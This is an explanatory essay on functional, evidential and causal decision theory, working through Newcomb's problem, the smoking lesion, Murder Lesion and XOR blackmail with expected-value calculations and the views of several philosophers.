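# Functional decision theory on blackmail, XOR blackmail and the smoking lesion

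## How the three decision theories compare options

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how to choose rationally among options. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), the two theories philosophers had mostly debated until then. Roughly, someone who follows EDT takes the act that would be the best news about her situation. Someone who follows CDT takes the act with the best effects. Someone who follows FDT asks which output of her own decision-making procedure would give the best results, counting every place where that output makes a difference. In everyday choices the three rules nearly always lead to the same act. They differ in some unusual cases, and much of the argument about FDT concerns three of these: the smoking lesion, XOR blackmail and mechanical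 blackmail.

The central idea slightly predates the name functional decision theory (FDT). In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) wanted a standard of good decisions for AI systems. They argued that an agent should compare her options by considering different logical outputs of her decision algorithm, with her physical movement following from each output. They called this updateless decision theory, after earlier work by Wei Dai. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later defended FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

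### One formula, three readings

EDT, CDT and FDT are all expected utility theories. For each act, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value she puts on each by its probability if she acts that way, and adds up the products. She then takes the act with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares write the total for an act a as

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

where the oⱼ are the outcomes, U(oⱼ) is the utility of each, and x is whatever the agent has observed so far. Sums of money in their examples stand for utility, so a million dollars is worth exactly a thousand times as much to the agent as a thousand dollars, and nobody has to worry about whether the rich care less for an extra dollar.

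The three theories differ only in how they interpret the hooked arrow in P(a ↪ oⱼ; x), the probability of outcome oⱼ in an imagined situation where the agent does a. To assign this probability, she has to decide what else is different in that situation. Yudkowsky and Soares call the imagined situation the agent's *hypothetical* for a. They compare it to notes on scratch paper, since she builds one for each option, uses it to find the option's value, and then discards it. Hypotheticals aren't beliefs, so two people can agree on every fact and on the value of every outcome, and still choose differently because they build their hypotheticals differently.

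### Newcomb's problem under EDT and CDT

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or take both. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already forecast this choice. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The contents of the boxes will not change now.

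Yudkowsky and Soares send three imaginary agents into the room: Eve, who follows EDT, Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT.

Eve builds her hypotheticals by conditioning, which is the ordinary way of revising probabilities on new information. She treats "I take one box" as though she had just learned it, and asks what else is then likely. In symbols,

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

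Here P stands for her probabilities, V for the utility she ends up with, and E for an expected value; "argmax" picks out the act that makes the expression largest. If Eve learned that she takes one box, she would be 99% sure that box B is full, and 0.99 × $1,000,000 is $990,000. If she learned that she takes both, she would be 99% sure that it is empty, and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 comes to $11,000. She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the larger figure in Eve's case, a slip, since they give $990,000 when they do the same sum for Fiona.)

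With these prizes, Eve would take one box even if the predictor were much less accurate, as long as the accuracy was above 50.05%. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this point to describe versions of the problem that people could actually stage, with a predictor who only exploits statistical patterns among the participants. However, Eve's method can't evaluate taking one box if she is already certain she will take both, because she can't condition on an event of probability zero.

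Carl thinks Eve has asked the wrong question, because learning that an act happened is different from doing it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Learning that a sensible person took the $1 would suggest that she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer.

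To build hypotheticals of this other kind, Carl needs a graph G of what causes what, in addition to his probabilities. For Newcomb's problem, the graph starts from the agent's predisposition, which is her tendency to take one box or two. Arrows run from the predisposition to her act and to the prediction, and another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of box B. The act and the contents of box B each have an arrow to the payoff. No arrow or chain of arrows leads from the act to the contents of box B.

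Carl *intervenes* on the act. He cuts the arrow that leads into it, sets the act to "one box" by hand, and recalculates only the things that lie further along the arrows from there. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this operation and writes it "do". Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same step with equations. Each variable in a causal model has an equation that determines it from its causes, and to intervene on a variable is to delete its equation and put a fixed value in its place everywhere else. Carl's rule is

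CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Let p be the probability that box B is full. Carl's choice does not affect whether the box is full, so p is the same in both of his hypotheticals. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is, so Carl takes both. Knowing what sort of agent he is, he should put p at about 1%, and so he expects about $11,000 from both boxes against $10,000 from box B alone.

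The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a good argument for Carl's choice to take both boxes. Suppose a friend has seen inside box B and will signal which choice would pay better. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice before she gives it. The usual argument against Carl is that people like him leave with $1,000, while people like Eve, who take only box B, leave with $1 million. Two-boxers reply that Eve was lucky in what the boxes contained but then made the worse choice.

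Philosophers have not settled this in more than fifty years. Neal sides with Carl in the realistic versions, but he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. In that version even CDT favours taking one box, because the participant could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and if she was the simulation, her choice would cause the predictor to fill the box.

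### FDT and subjunctive dependence

Fiona also performs surgery on a graph, at a different place. She thinks of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Her graph has a node for that output where Carl's has a predisposition. One arrow runs from it to her act and another to the prediction, because a good predictor has in effect worked out what the function returns. Fiona intervenes on this node:

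FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The expression inside "do" is a variable in Fiona's model of the world that represents the output of her procedure when its inputs are P, G and x. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the rule as a slogan, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." When Fiona sets the output to "one box", her act and the prediction change with it, box B is 99% likely to be full, and the hypothetical is worth $990,000. When she sets it to "two boxes", the box is 99% likely to be empty and the hypothetical is worth $11,000. She therefore takes one box, and her figures are the same as Eve's.

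The formulas also differ in how they use the observation x. Carl revises his probabilities based on what he has seen and then intervenes. Fiona uses what she has seen to choose which node to intervene on, which is the output of her function *for that observation*, and she allows that she might never have made the observation if that output had been different. This difference doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing informative before choosing, but it matters a good deal once a blackmail letter has arrived.

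An obvious objection is that Fiona can predict herself. She is nearly certain that she will take one box and that box B is therefore full, so why doesn't she take both? Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this objection imagines the choice as Carl does, with her act changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same. Fiona thinks that is a mistake. For her to take both boxes, her function would have to return "two boxes", and in that hypothetical the predictor has forecast this and left box B empty. She doesn't think that a signal travels back in time. A causal decision theorist will say that this answer only restates the disagreement, and that seems right, but it does show that Fiona is consistent.

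A relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence* justifies the arrow from the function to the prediction. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same, although neither machine affects the other, because both are computing the same sum. Similarly, an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of her both depend on the output of her decision function. The predictor's mistakes weaken this dependence without removing it, just as a faulty circuit might cause an error in one of the calculators. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

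Now suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. In her hypotheticals, Fiona keeps the match between the calculators' sums but not the match between their colours. Levinstein and Soares apply this distinction to Newcomb's problem. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed Fiona who knows this takes both boxes too, since the forecast doesn't depend on what her function returns. An impressive record of correct forecasts is therefore not enough to make her leave the $1,000 behind; she also has to know how the predictor makes them.

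Fiona's method has two problems that Carl's lacks. Her decision function is fixed and can return only one output for a given input, so at least one of her hypotheticals supposes something logically impossible. Her method also needs a dependence graph, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as given without offering a general method for drawing it. These problems don't change the advice when everything correlated with the act is an effect of the act, because all three formulas then yield the same values and Eve, Carl and Fiona make the same choice.

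### Managing the news

Causal decision theorists object that EDT recommends choosing acts to get good news about matters outside one's control. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". According to Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the evidential agent favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already distinguished an act's value as news from its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

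Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind when he accused EDT of managing the news, and Eve does seem to do that there. She gives up a certain $1,000 and, on Carl's view, gets only a sign that she is rich. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT has this fault but deny that Newcomb's problem reveals it. They divide the facts into those downstream of the act, which it influences, and those upstream, which it does not. Carl weights each possible upstream fact K by its unconditional probability, Pr(K). Eve weights it by Pr(K | A), its probability given her act A, and so treats the act as evidence about facts it does not influence. Fiona's formula has the same form as Carl's, but she counts whatever her decision function influences as downstream, including the prediction. One can object that she draws the line in the wrong place, and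 Isaacs and Levinstein expect causal decision theorists to do so, but she isn't managing the news. Since Fiona also takes one box, taking one box is not enough to show that an agent has this fault.

A case would be better evidence against EDT if Eve (EDT) made a plainly bad choice that Carl (CDT) and Fiona (FDT) both avoided. Yudkowsky and Soares offer two such cases. In the smoking lesion, a bodily defect causes both a love of smoking and cancer. In XOR blackmail, a truthful letter asks for $1,000, and only recipients without termites ever pay. They use a third case, mechanical blackmail, against CDT as well as EDT. In it, a blackmailer runs a program that will publish a victim's ruinous secret unless the victim pays, and she runs it only on people she predicts will pay.

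| Case | Eve (EDT) | Carl (CDT) | Fiona (FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | refrains | smokes | smokes |
| XOR blackmail | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Mechanical blackmail | pays | pays | refuses |

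## The smoking lesion: a common cause is not a prediction

The philosopher Brian Skyrms published the smoking lesion problem in 1980. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is deciding whether to smoke. She lives in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer, but smokers get it far more often than non-smokers because an arterial lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. The cancer is always fatal, and 99% of people with the lesion develop it, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent cannot find out whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. She values smoking at $1,000, even if she dies soon, and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

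It seems clear that she should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. Refraining would deprive her of a pleasure without protecting her from anything. But the case looks very much like Newcomb's problem, where Fiona leaves $1,000 behind.

### Newcomb's problem with the names changed

Gibbard and Harper pointed out the likeness in 1978. In both problems, something that the agent's act does not influence settles whether she gets the $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to take a certain $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares show that for Eve and Carl the likeness is complete. They take the models from Newcomb's problem and change only the labels:

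| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Disposed to take one box, or both | No lesion, or lesion |
| Predictor forecasts one box, or both | No cancer, or cancer |
| Box B full, or empty | Agent lives, or dies |
| Takes one box, or both | Refrains, or smokes |

Eve's figures are therefore the same as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains. Although these figures treat smoking as certain proof of the lesion, she would also refrain if the link were strong but imperfect. Carl smokes because smoking is worth $1,000 more to him whatever the chance of cancer.

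Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent has to treat the two problems alike, either smoking and taking both boxes or refraining and taking one. Causal decision theorists have used this to argue against one-boxing. They say that refraining is clearly foolish, and that leaving the $1,000 in box A is foolish in the same way. Anyone who wants to smoke and also take one box has to find a relevant difference between a lesion and a predictor.

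### Fiona's calculation

Fiona's graph for the smoking lesion differs from her graph for Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's predictor has modelled how she decides, but whether she develops cancer doesn't depend on any such model. In the smoking lesion graph, the output of her decision function therefore has an arrow to her act and none to the cancer.

The lesion complicates the problem by making people love smoking. This changes the agent's utilities, which are inputs to her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give Fiona two possible utility functions. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at minus $1 if she doesn't. The same procedure with different inputs counts as two different functions, and the lesion determines which one controls her act, but Fiona cannot tell which one she is running.

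Suppose that she does in fact have the lesion. Let p be the probability she gives to having it, and let q be the probability she gives to smoking if she lacked it. She sets the output of the function that she is running, first to "smoke" and then to "refrain", and gets

smoke: p × $11,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the value of her 1% chance of surviving with the lesion, and the $990,000 is the value of her 99% chance of surviving without it. The (1 − p) terms are identical because a different function would control her act if she didn't have the lesion. Smoking is therefore worth p × $1,000 more than refraining. An agent who dislikes smoking won't smoke, so the correct value of q is 0. If p is one half, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining is worth $500,000.

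Fiona's reasoning is strange because she weighs her options using a love of smoking that she does not know she has. But p is the same in both of her hypotheticals, so she isn't managing the news by treating refraining as a way to become someone without the lesion.

Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that the two problems differ, using a test that does not depend on FDT. In the test, Carl can accept or reject two binding commitments. The first takes effect before the predictor makes her forecast and obliges him to take only box B. The second takes effect before the cancer spreads and obliges him not to smoke. Carl will gladly accept the first, because it will cause the predictor to fill box B, but he will reject the second, because it won't cause him to live.

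So even a causal decision theorist must accept that a predictor responds to facts about the agent that have no effect on whether the agent has the lesion. But the test does not show that Carl should take one box if he made no commitment before the predictor left. He can say that a late choice, unlike an early commitment, does not affect the forecast.

### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theorists have a reply that would make all this unnecessary. Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s, and it is called the "tickle defence" after the felt urge to smoke. The lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, so an agent who notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion. She learns nothing more about it by smoking, and refraining does not remove the evidence. Given the urge, her probability of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes.

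Suppose the urge makes Eve 90% sure that she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 89.2%. Refraining is worth $108,000 and smoking is worth $109,000, so she smokes, using only ordinary conditional probabilities.

Neal suspects that this is too clever. He thinks people judge that the agent should smoke because they see that smoking doesn't cause the cancer, and that the defence is an attempt to remove causation from their reasoning afterwards. That may be true as psychology, but it doesn't show that the defence fails. A more serious problem, for anyone who likes EDT because it recommends one box, is that the same defence can also make Eve take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

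Yudkowsky and Soares accept the defence, but they also call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it, because it gives Eve false beliefs. Suppose she lives among agents who all follow EDT. They reason as she does, so none of them smokes, with or without the lesion, and the correlation that frightened her does not exist. To make her beliefs true, one would have to put her among people who decide differently from her, and then keep her ignorant of both that fact and her own desires.

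Sjölander makes nearly the same point from statistics. In his model, an agent's decision theory and her beliefs about the population fully determine the act of anyone who follows EDT or CDT. The lesion can therefore affect who smokes only if some people follow neither theory. Fiona's beliefs can be true without such people, because in a population of Fionas those with the lesion smoke and those without it refrain, which preserves the correlation.

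The smoking lesion shows how FDT can recommend smoking and one-boxing by the same rule, but it is weak evidence against EDT because Eve has a good defence and a fair complaint. Levinstein and Soares avoid the case in *Cheating Death in Damascus* for these reasons and use XOR blackmail, where Eve's knowledge of her own desires doesn't help her.

### From the lesion to Newcomb's problem in small steps

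Neal tries to rescue the smoking lesion problem by changing how the lesion works. In his version, everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows the facts about cancer, yet only some people smoke, so the lesion must affect how they decide. Those who have it tend to reason like Carl, and those who lack it tend to reason like Eve. Because no urge reveals the lesion beforehand, deciding to smoke gives an agent new evidence of having it.

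Two defenders of the tickle defence had already dismissed this possibility. Eells held that a common cause could influence a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her choice of decision rule. Neal replies that people plainly make mistakes about decision theory, and that careful thinkers have persisted in them for decades. Arif Ahmed objected that any realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard that smoking was a sign of it, and that EDT and CDT agree in their case. Neal stipulates in reply that everybody has heard this. He admits that his story is far-fetched, though it is hardly more so than the original.

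Neal thinks the agent should still smoke. He also asks whether she should pay a small sum to find out if she has the lesion, supposing the knowledge has no value in itself. Carl would not pay, since he will smoke whatever the answer is. Eve apparently would pay and then smoke whatever the answer was, which Neal finds clearly irrational.

His next case is an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor makes a single forecast for the whole population. She fills every box B if most people would take one box, and leaves every box B empty if most would take both. Participants know that 80% of people choose the same way, but not which way. A participant who thinks she is typical should be 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does, so Eve takes one box. But because every box B is full or every box B is empty, two-boxers in any one population leave with exactly $1,000 more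 than one-boxers, so one-boxing can't be defended on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer.

Neal then considers a predictor who sorts people into categories and makes one forecast for each category. Neal's sample categories depend on whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. The choice and the forecast are correlated because they have common causes, as smoking and cancer do. Neal argues that if it is right to smoke, it is right to take both boxes here.

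Ahmed replies to such arguments that an agent faces a different problem after she learns about the common cause, because her act is no longer evidence of anything. He sees nothing wrong with choosing one way before learning it and another way after. Neal's series won't persuade someone who would give this reply at every step, but it challenges anyone who smokes in the altered lesion case and takes one box against a predictor who knows only her height and education.

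Fiona mostly agrees with Neal. She takes both boxes against a predictor who goes by height and place of birth, just as she does against one who looks only at eye colour, because such a predictor is in effect a smoking lesion. The impersonal version is harder because the forecast rests on what other people chose. If many of them reason much as Fiona does, her output is connected to theirs. The strength of that connection depends on how similar two ways of reasoning must be for their outputs to be connected, and Levinstein and Soares say that FDT still needs an account of this.

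### How sharp is the line?

In *A critique of functional decision theory*, a mostly negative assessment, MacAskill (2019) questioned the boundary between correlation and prediction. Improving the eye-colour predictor in small steps shows the difficulty. She could also ask what the participant studied, then which books on decision theory the participant has read, then how the participant would settle some similar puzzles. In the last step, she could simulate the participant's thoughts. Fiona takes both boxes at the start of this series and one box at the end, so she must switch somewhere.

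A switch is not absurd in itself, because Yudkowsky and Soares allow dependence to be weaker or stronger, and their formula gives a threshold. With the usual prizes, Fiona takes one box if changing her output from "two boxes" to "one box" would raise the probability of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000). But they give no way to find out how much this change would raise the probability for a predictor somewhere in the middle.

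Murder Lesion, a case the philosopher James Joyce discussed in 2012, is a lesion problem that tests the boundary between a common cause and a prediction. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot and cares only about whether shooting will help her fellow citizens. Twenty per cent of the population have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80 per cent shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10 per cent shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss -30, and not shooting 0.

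Out of every hundred people, then, sixteen shoot and miss while eight shoot and hit. Eve sees that two thirds of shooters have the lesion, so she doesn't shoot. Carl at first gives the lesion a 20% chance and values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But being inclined to shoot is evidence that he has the lesion. On Joyce's version of CDT, he revises until he puts the lesion at 25%, where shooting is worth 0, the same as not shooting, and he may do either. Levinstein and Soares think this gives very bad results when the correlation is nearly perfect. Carl would still shoot a quarter of the time, would almost always miss, and would lose 7.5 on average, whereas he would lose nothing if he never shot.

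Levinstein and Soares explain why Fiona can't copy Carl's graph and replace his act with the output of her function. Carl's graph has an arrow from the lesion to the act. In Fiona's graph, that arrow would mean that the lesion changes what her function returns for given inputs, which nothing can do. In the smoking lesion, the lesion could change her desires and so select a different function. Here it doesn't affect her desires, so it has to bypass her reasoning some other way, and the description of the case doesn't specify how.

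Levinstein and Soares therefore supply a mechanism in which the lesion affects which of two built-in routines a person has. One routine sometimes shoots automatically, and the other sometimes abstains automatically. The rest of the time, both follow FDT's advice. Fiona ignores the automatic cases because her output makes no difference to them. In the remaining cases, the lesion has its ordinary 20% chance, so shooting is worth 2 on average, and she shoots. Shooters as a group may still do worse than the rest, but Levinstein and Soares attribute that to the automatic shooters, who would shoot whatever FDT advised. Their answer is consistent, but it relies on details they had to add to the case, and they say that adding different details could make other solutions correct.

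### Who draws the graph?

The main objection to FDT's treatment of the smoking lesion is that Fiona chooses differently there than in Newcomb's problem only because someone has drawn an arrow to the prediction and left out an arrow to the cancer. Eve needs only probabilities, and those are the same in both problems. If whoever drew the arrows was guided by intuitions about the cases, the verdict can't count as independent support for FDT.

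Fiona's choice can depend on how the causal graph is drawn, as a case of Andy Egan's shows. Fiona can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to be rid of them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would rather live among psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various circumstances. On that view, whether Fiona is a psychopath depends on the output of her decision function, so she doesn't press the button. They allow in a note that one could instead model psychopathy like the lesion in Murder Lesion, as something that bypasses her reasoning. She would then rely on her initial probability of being a psychopath and would press the button if that probability were low enough.

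Carl also needs a graph, but he has ways to check his. Researchers could randomly assign people to smoke or not, as Neal imagines, and see whether the smokers got more cancer. No experiment can make a fixed function return a different output for the same input. Levinstein and Soares say that the agent's conditional probabilities partly reveal subjunctive dependence, but that doesn't help much to distinguish a lesion from a predictor when their probabilities match. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Pearl has explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's methods can solve it.

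Sjölander offers a possible substitute for part of the missing account. He uses the smoking lesion as his running example and complains that decision theorists, including Levinstein and Soares, declare one theory better than another without saying what they mean by "better". He measures a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could get everyone to follow it, perhaps through education. He treats a person's decision theory as an ordinary variable with causes and effects.

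In his model of the smoking lesion, the decision theory affects a person's welfare only through whether she smokes, so CDT does at least as well as EDT given accurate beliefs. A rule that he calls personal decision theory does at least as well as either, because each person considers the effects on herself rather than the average effect on the population. In Newcomb's problem, a person's decision theory may also affect the forecast. CDT does better if moving people from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box forecast by less than $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. Otherwise, EDT does at least as well. This threshold is the same as Fiona's, but it applies to an effect that one could in principle measure by teaching people different theories and recording the predictor's forecasts.

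Sjölander does not evaluate FDT, and his measure answers a policy-maker's question. Carl could agree that schools should teach children to take one box, for the same reason he would have signed the commitment before the forecast, but he would still take both boxes once he was in the room.

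## XOR blackmail: paying for good news

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, but she doesn't know whether it is true. A greedy predictor with a reputation for strict honesty finds out, and also predicts how she would respond to a certain letter. The letter states that the predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true (hence "XOR", short for "exclusive or"): the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The homeowner receives the letter. Should she pay?

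Soares and Fallenstein published the first version in 2015 and called it Evidential Blackmail. Their recipient is an AI system that plays the stock market and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read the system's source code finds out whether the scandal is coming and asks for $100 million on the same terms. Yudkowsky later called the case the termite dilemma, and objected that it isn't blackmail in the usual sense. The predictor didn't put the termites in the house and doesn't threaten to do anything if the homeowner refuses.

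If the predictor never makes mistakes, only two of the four combinations of letter and termites are possible for any given homeowner:

| | Letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No termites, loses $1,000 | Termites, loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | Termites, loses $1,000,000 | No termites, loses nothing |

### Eve's reasoning and what it costs

After receiving the letter, Eve (EDT) would take paying as proof that the house has no termites and refusing as proof that it does. She therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so she pays. The original chance of termites doesn't affect this calculation, and she would pay even if it had been one in a billion.

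Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and compare 10,000 homeowners who would pay with 10,000 who would refuse. Each group has 100 infested houses. The predictor writes to the 9,900 payers whose houses are sound and collects $9.9 million. The other 100 payers get no letter and lose $100 million to termites. Among the refusers, the predictor can truthfully write only to the 100 with termites. They also lose $100 million to termites, but they pay the predictor nothing and learn of the infestation from its letter. The average loss is therefore $10,990 per payer and $10,000 per refuser.

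The gap is much larger with the 2015 figures. A system that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, including $99.6 million paid to the researcher, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any competent predictor who knows Eve can take money from her by sending "cleverly-crafted items of good news".

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2017, Soares says the case works with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and probably with one who is right only 51% of the time if termites cost enough compared with the payment. With a 1% chance of termites and 99% accuracy, Eve's probability of termites is about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses, so she pays. At 51% accuracy, the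 two probabilities differ so little that the good news is worth only about $790, so she keeps her $1,000. At 52%, it is worth nearly $1,600, so she pays.

### Two ways to refuse

Carl (CDT) refuses because the house either had termites or didn't before he decided. Whatever the probability of termites, paying leaves him $1,000 worse off. He would say that if he had paid, the letter would still have come, the house would still have had termites, and he would have lost another $1,000. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, he is imagining that an infallible predictor has made an error.

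In the graph that Fiona (FDT) uses, the output of her decision function affects the forecast, and so whether the letter comes, but it doesn't affect the termites. If her function had returned "pay", the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter to an infested house. With a 1% chance of termites, she calculates an expected value of −$10,990 for paying and −$10,000 for refusing, so she refuses.

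In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares get a difference of $1,000, whatever the chance of termites, because they charge Fiona for the payment even when no letter comes asking for it. The difference should be $1,000 multiplied by the chance that there are no termites, or $990 here, but Fiona refuses to pay on either figure.

Fiona's reason for refusing is odd. She knows that she refuses, so once the letter comes she can work out that she has termites. In an infested house, the output "pay" would have led to no letter and no payment, and she would have lost $1,000,000 anyway. Her $990 advantage in the corrected sum comes entirely from the possibility that the house is sound, which she still counts because she doesn't use the letter to revise the probability of termites. Carl refuses because he would otherwise hand over $1,000, whereas Fiona refuses because of a payment she would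 make only if the house were sound, even though she knows it is infested.

Soares's correspondent was suspicious of this. He thought that refusing is the best plan beforehand, but that once a perfect predictor has sent the letter, a homeowner who pays must have a house without termites, so she seems able to get rid of them by paying. Soares replies that she has no control over the termites. She controls only whether the letter comes when the house has termites or when it doesn't, and the question is whether to spend $1,000 to make sure that it comes only to a sound house. He advises her to reason as if she did not yet know whether her situation was consistent, and says that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". To make the forecast, the predictor has to imagine her holding the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse even there, the predictor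 cannot truthfully send the letter to a sound house.

This explains why it is good to be someone who refuses. A homeowner who is certain her letter is real may doubt that she should still care about situations the predictor only imagined. If so, she can refuse for Carl's reason.

### Why self-knowledge doesn't rescue Eve

The tickle defence doesn't help Eve, because the letter connects the termites to the payment itself and not to any urge she could notice beforehand. Suppose she knows all her desires and is 99.9% sure she will pay. She is then 99.9% sure the house is sound, but refusing would still be terrible news, so she pays.

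An EDT agent would refuse to pay if she were already certain that she would refuse, because she could not then condition on paying. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this defends EDT. Following James Joyce, they argue that EDT can't be the correct theory of choice if it works only when somebody else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

Another proposed remedy is ratification, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced. It requires that an act still look best when the agent assumes she has decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this doesn't help Eve either. If she has decided to pay, a last-minute refusal would still mean termites, so paying still looks best. If she has decided to refuse, a last-minute payment would mean no termites, so refusing fails the test.

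However, this reasoning assumes that the predictor foresees Eve's final act, including any slip between deciding and acting. If the predictor foresees only her decision, the house is sound on the supposition that she has decided to pay and infested on the supposition that she has decided to refuse. In either case, her final act makes no difference to the house, so she would rather keep her $1,000, and only refusing passes. Ratification can therefore keep Eve from paying this version of the predictor, but similar reasoning makes her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

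### The argument that EDT manages the news

XOR blackmail supports Lewis's accusation against EDT with an argument that can be set out in five premises:

1. Whether the house has termites does not depend on whether the homeowner pays.
2. Once the letter has come, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites.
3. EDT tells her to pay because of this evidence.
4. Paying costs her $1,000 and brings about nothing that she wants.
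5. It is irrational to pay for something that brings about nothing one wants, merely because paying is a good sign.

If all five premises are true, EDT gives irrational advice. Fiona can accept this argument and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. A defender of EDT can hardly dispute the first four, so has to deny the fifth.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the fault with a simpler case, the Cosmic Ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose Eve believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her and that she would lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1, which makes her belief true. If Carl or Fiona were warned that they almost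 always take the $1, they would ignore the warning and take the $100, making the warning false.

The case is less damaging to EDT than it looks, because Eve takes the $1 only if she holds a very peculiar belief. She must think that she is less than about nine times as likely to take the $100 deliberately as to be struck by a ray. XOR blackmail is better evidence against EDT, because Eve pays however likely she thinks she is to pay, unless she is certain that she will refuse.

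### Conditioning on the act, or updating on the letter?

Eve can point out that recipients of the letter who pay lose $1,000, while those who refuse lose $1,000,000. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem make much the same argument. But the predictor chose the recipients. Of the 20,000 homeowners, she wrote to 9,900 payers with sound houses and 100 refusers with infested ones, so the difference in their losses is mostly due to the condition of their houses.

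Even Eve would commit to refusing if someone offered her a binding choice between paying and refusing before the predictor made its forecast. Neither commitment is evidence about termites at that stage, so she compares an expected loss of $10,990 if she commits to paying with one of $10,000 if she commits to refusing.

Between this sensible choice and the later payment, Eve updates on the letter, revising her probabilities in light of it, and then treats her own act as further evidence. Removing either step would stop her paying. Carl also updates on the letter, but he refuses to pay because he doesn't treat his act as evidence about the termites, so updating alone can't produce the mistake. This suggests that the fault lies in treating the act as evidence, although an evidentialist could keep that step and still avoid paying by choosing her policy before looking at the letter.

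Some evidentialists would rather keep both steps. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a loss that looks certain from an earlier point of view is irrelevant to an agent who never held that view. An agent who can change how she will make future decisions should do so, but she should judge the change by what she believes when she makes it. By this standard, if Eve had never thought about such letters, she has nothing to regret when she pays in response to the first one. She should then bind herself to refuse the next, if she can, which limits how often a predictor can exploit her.

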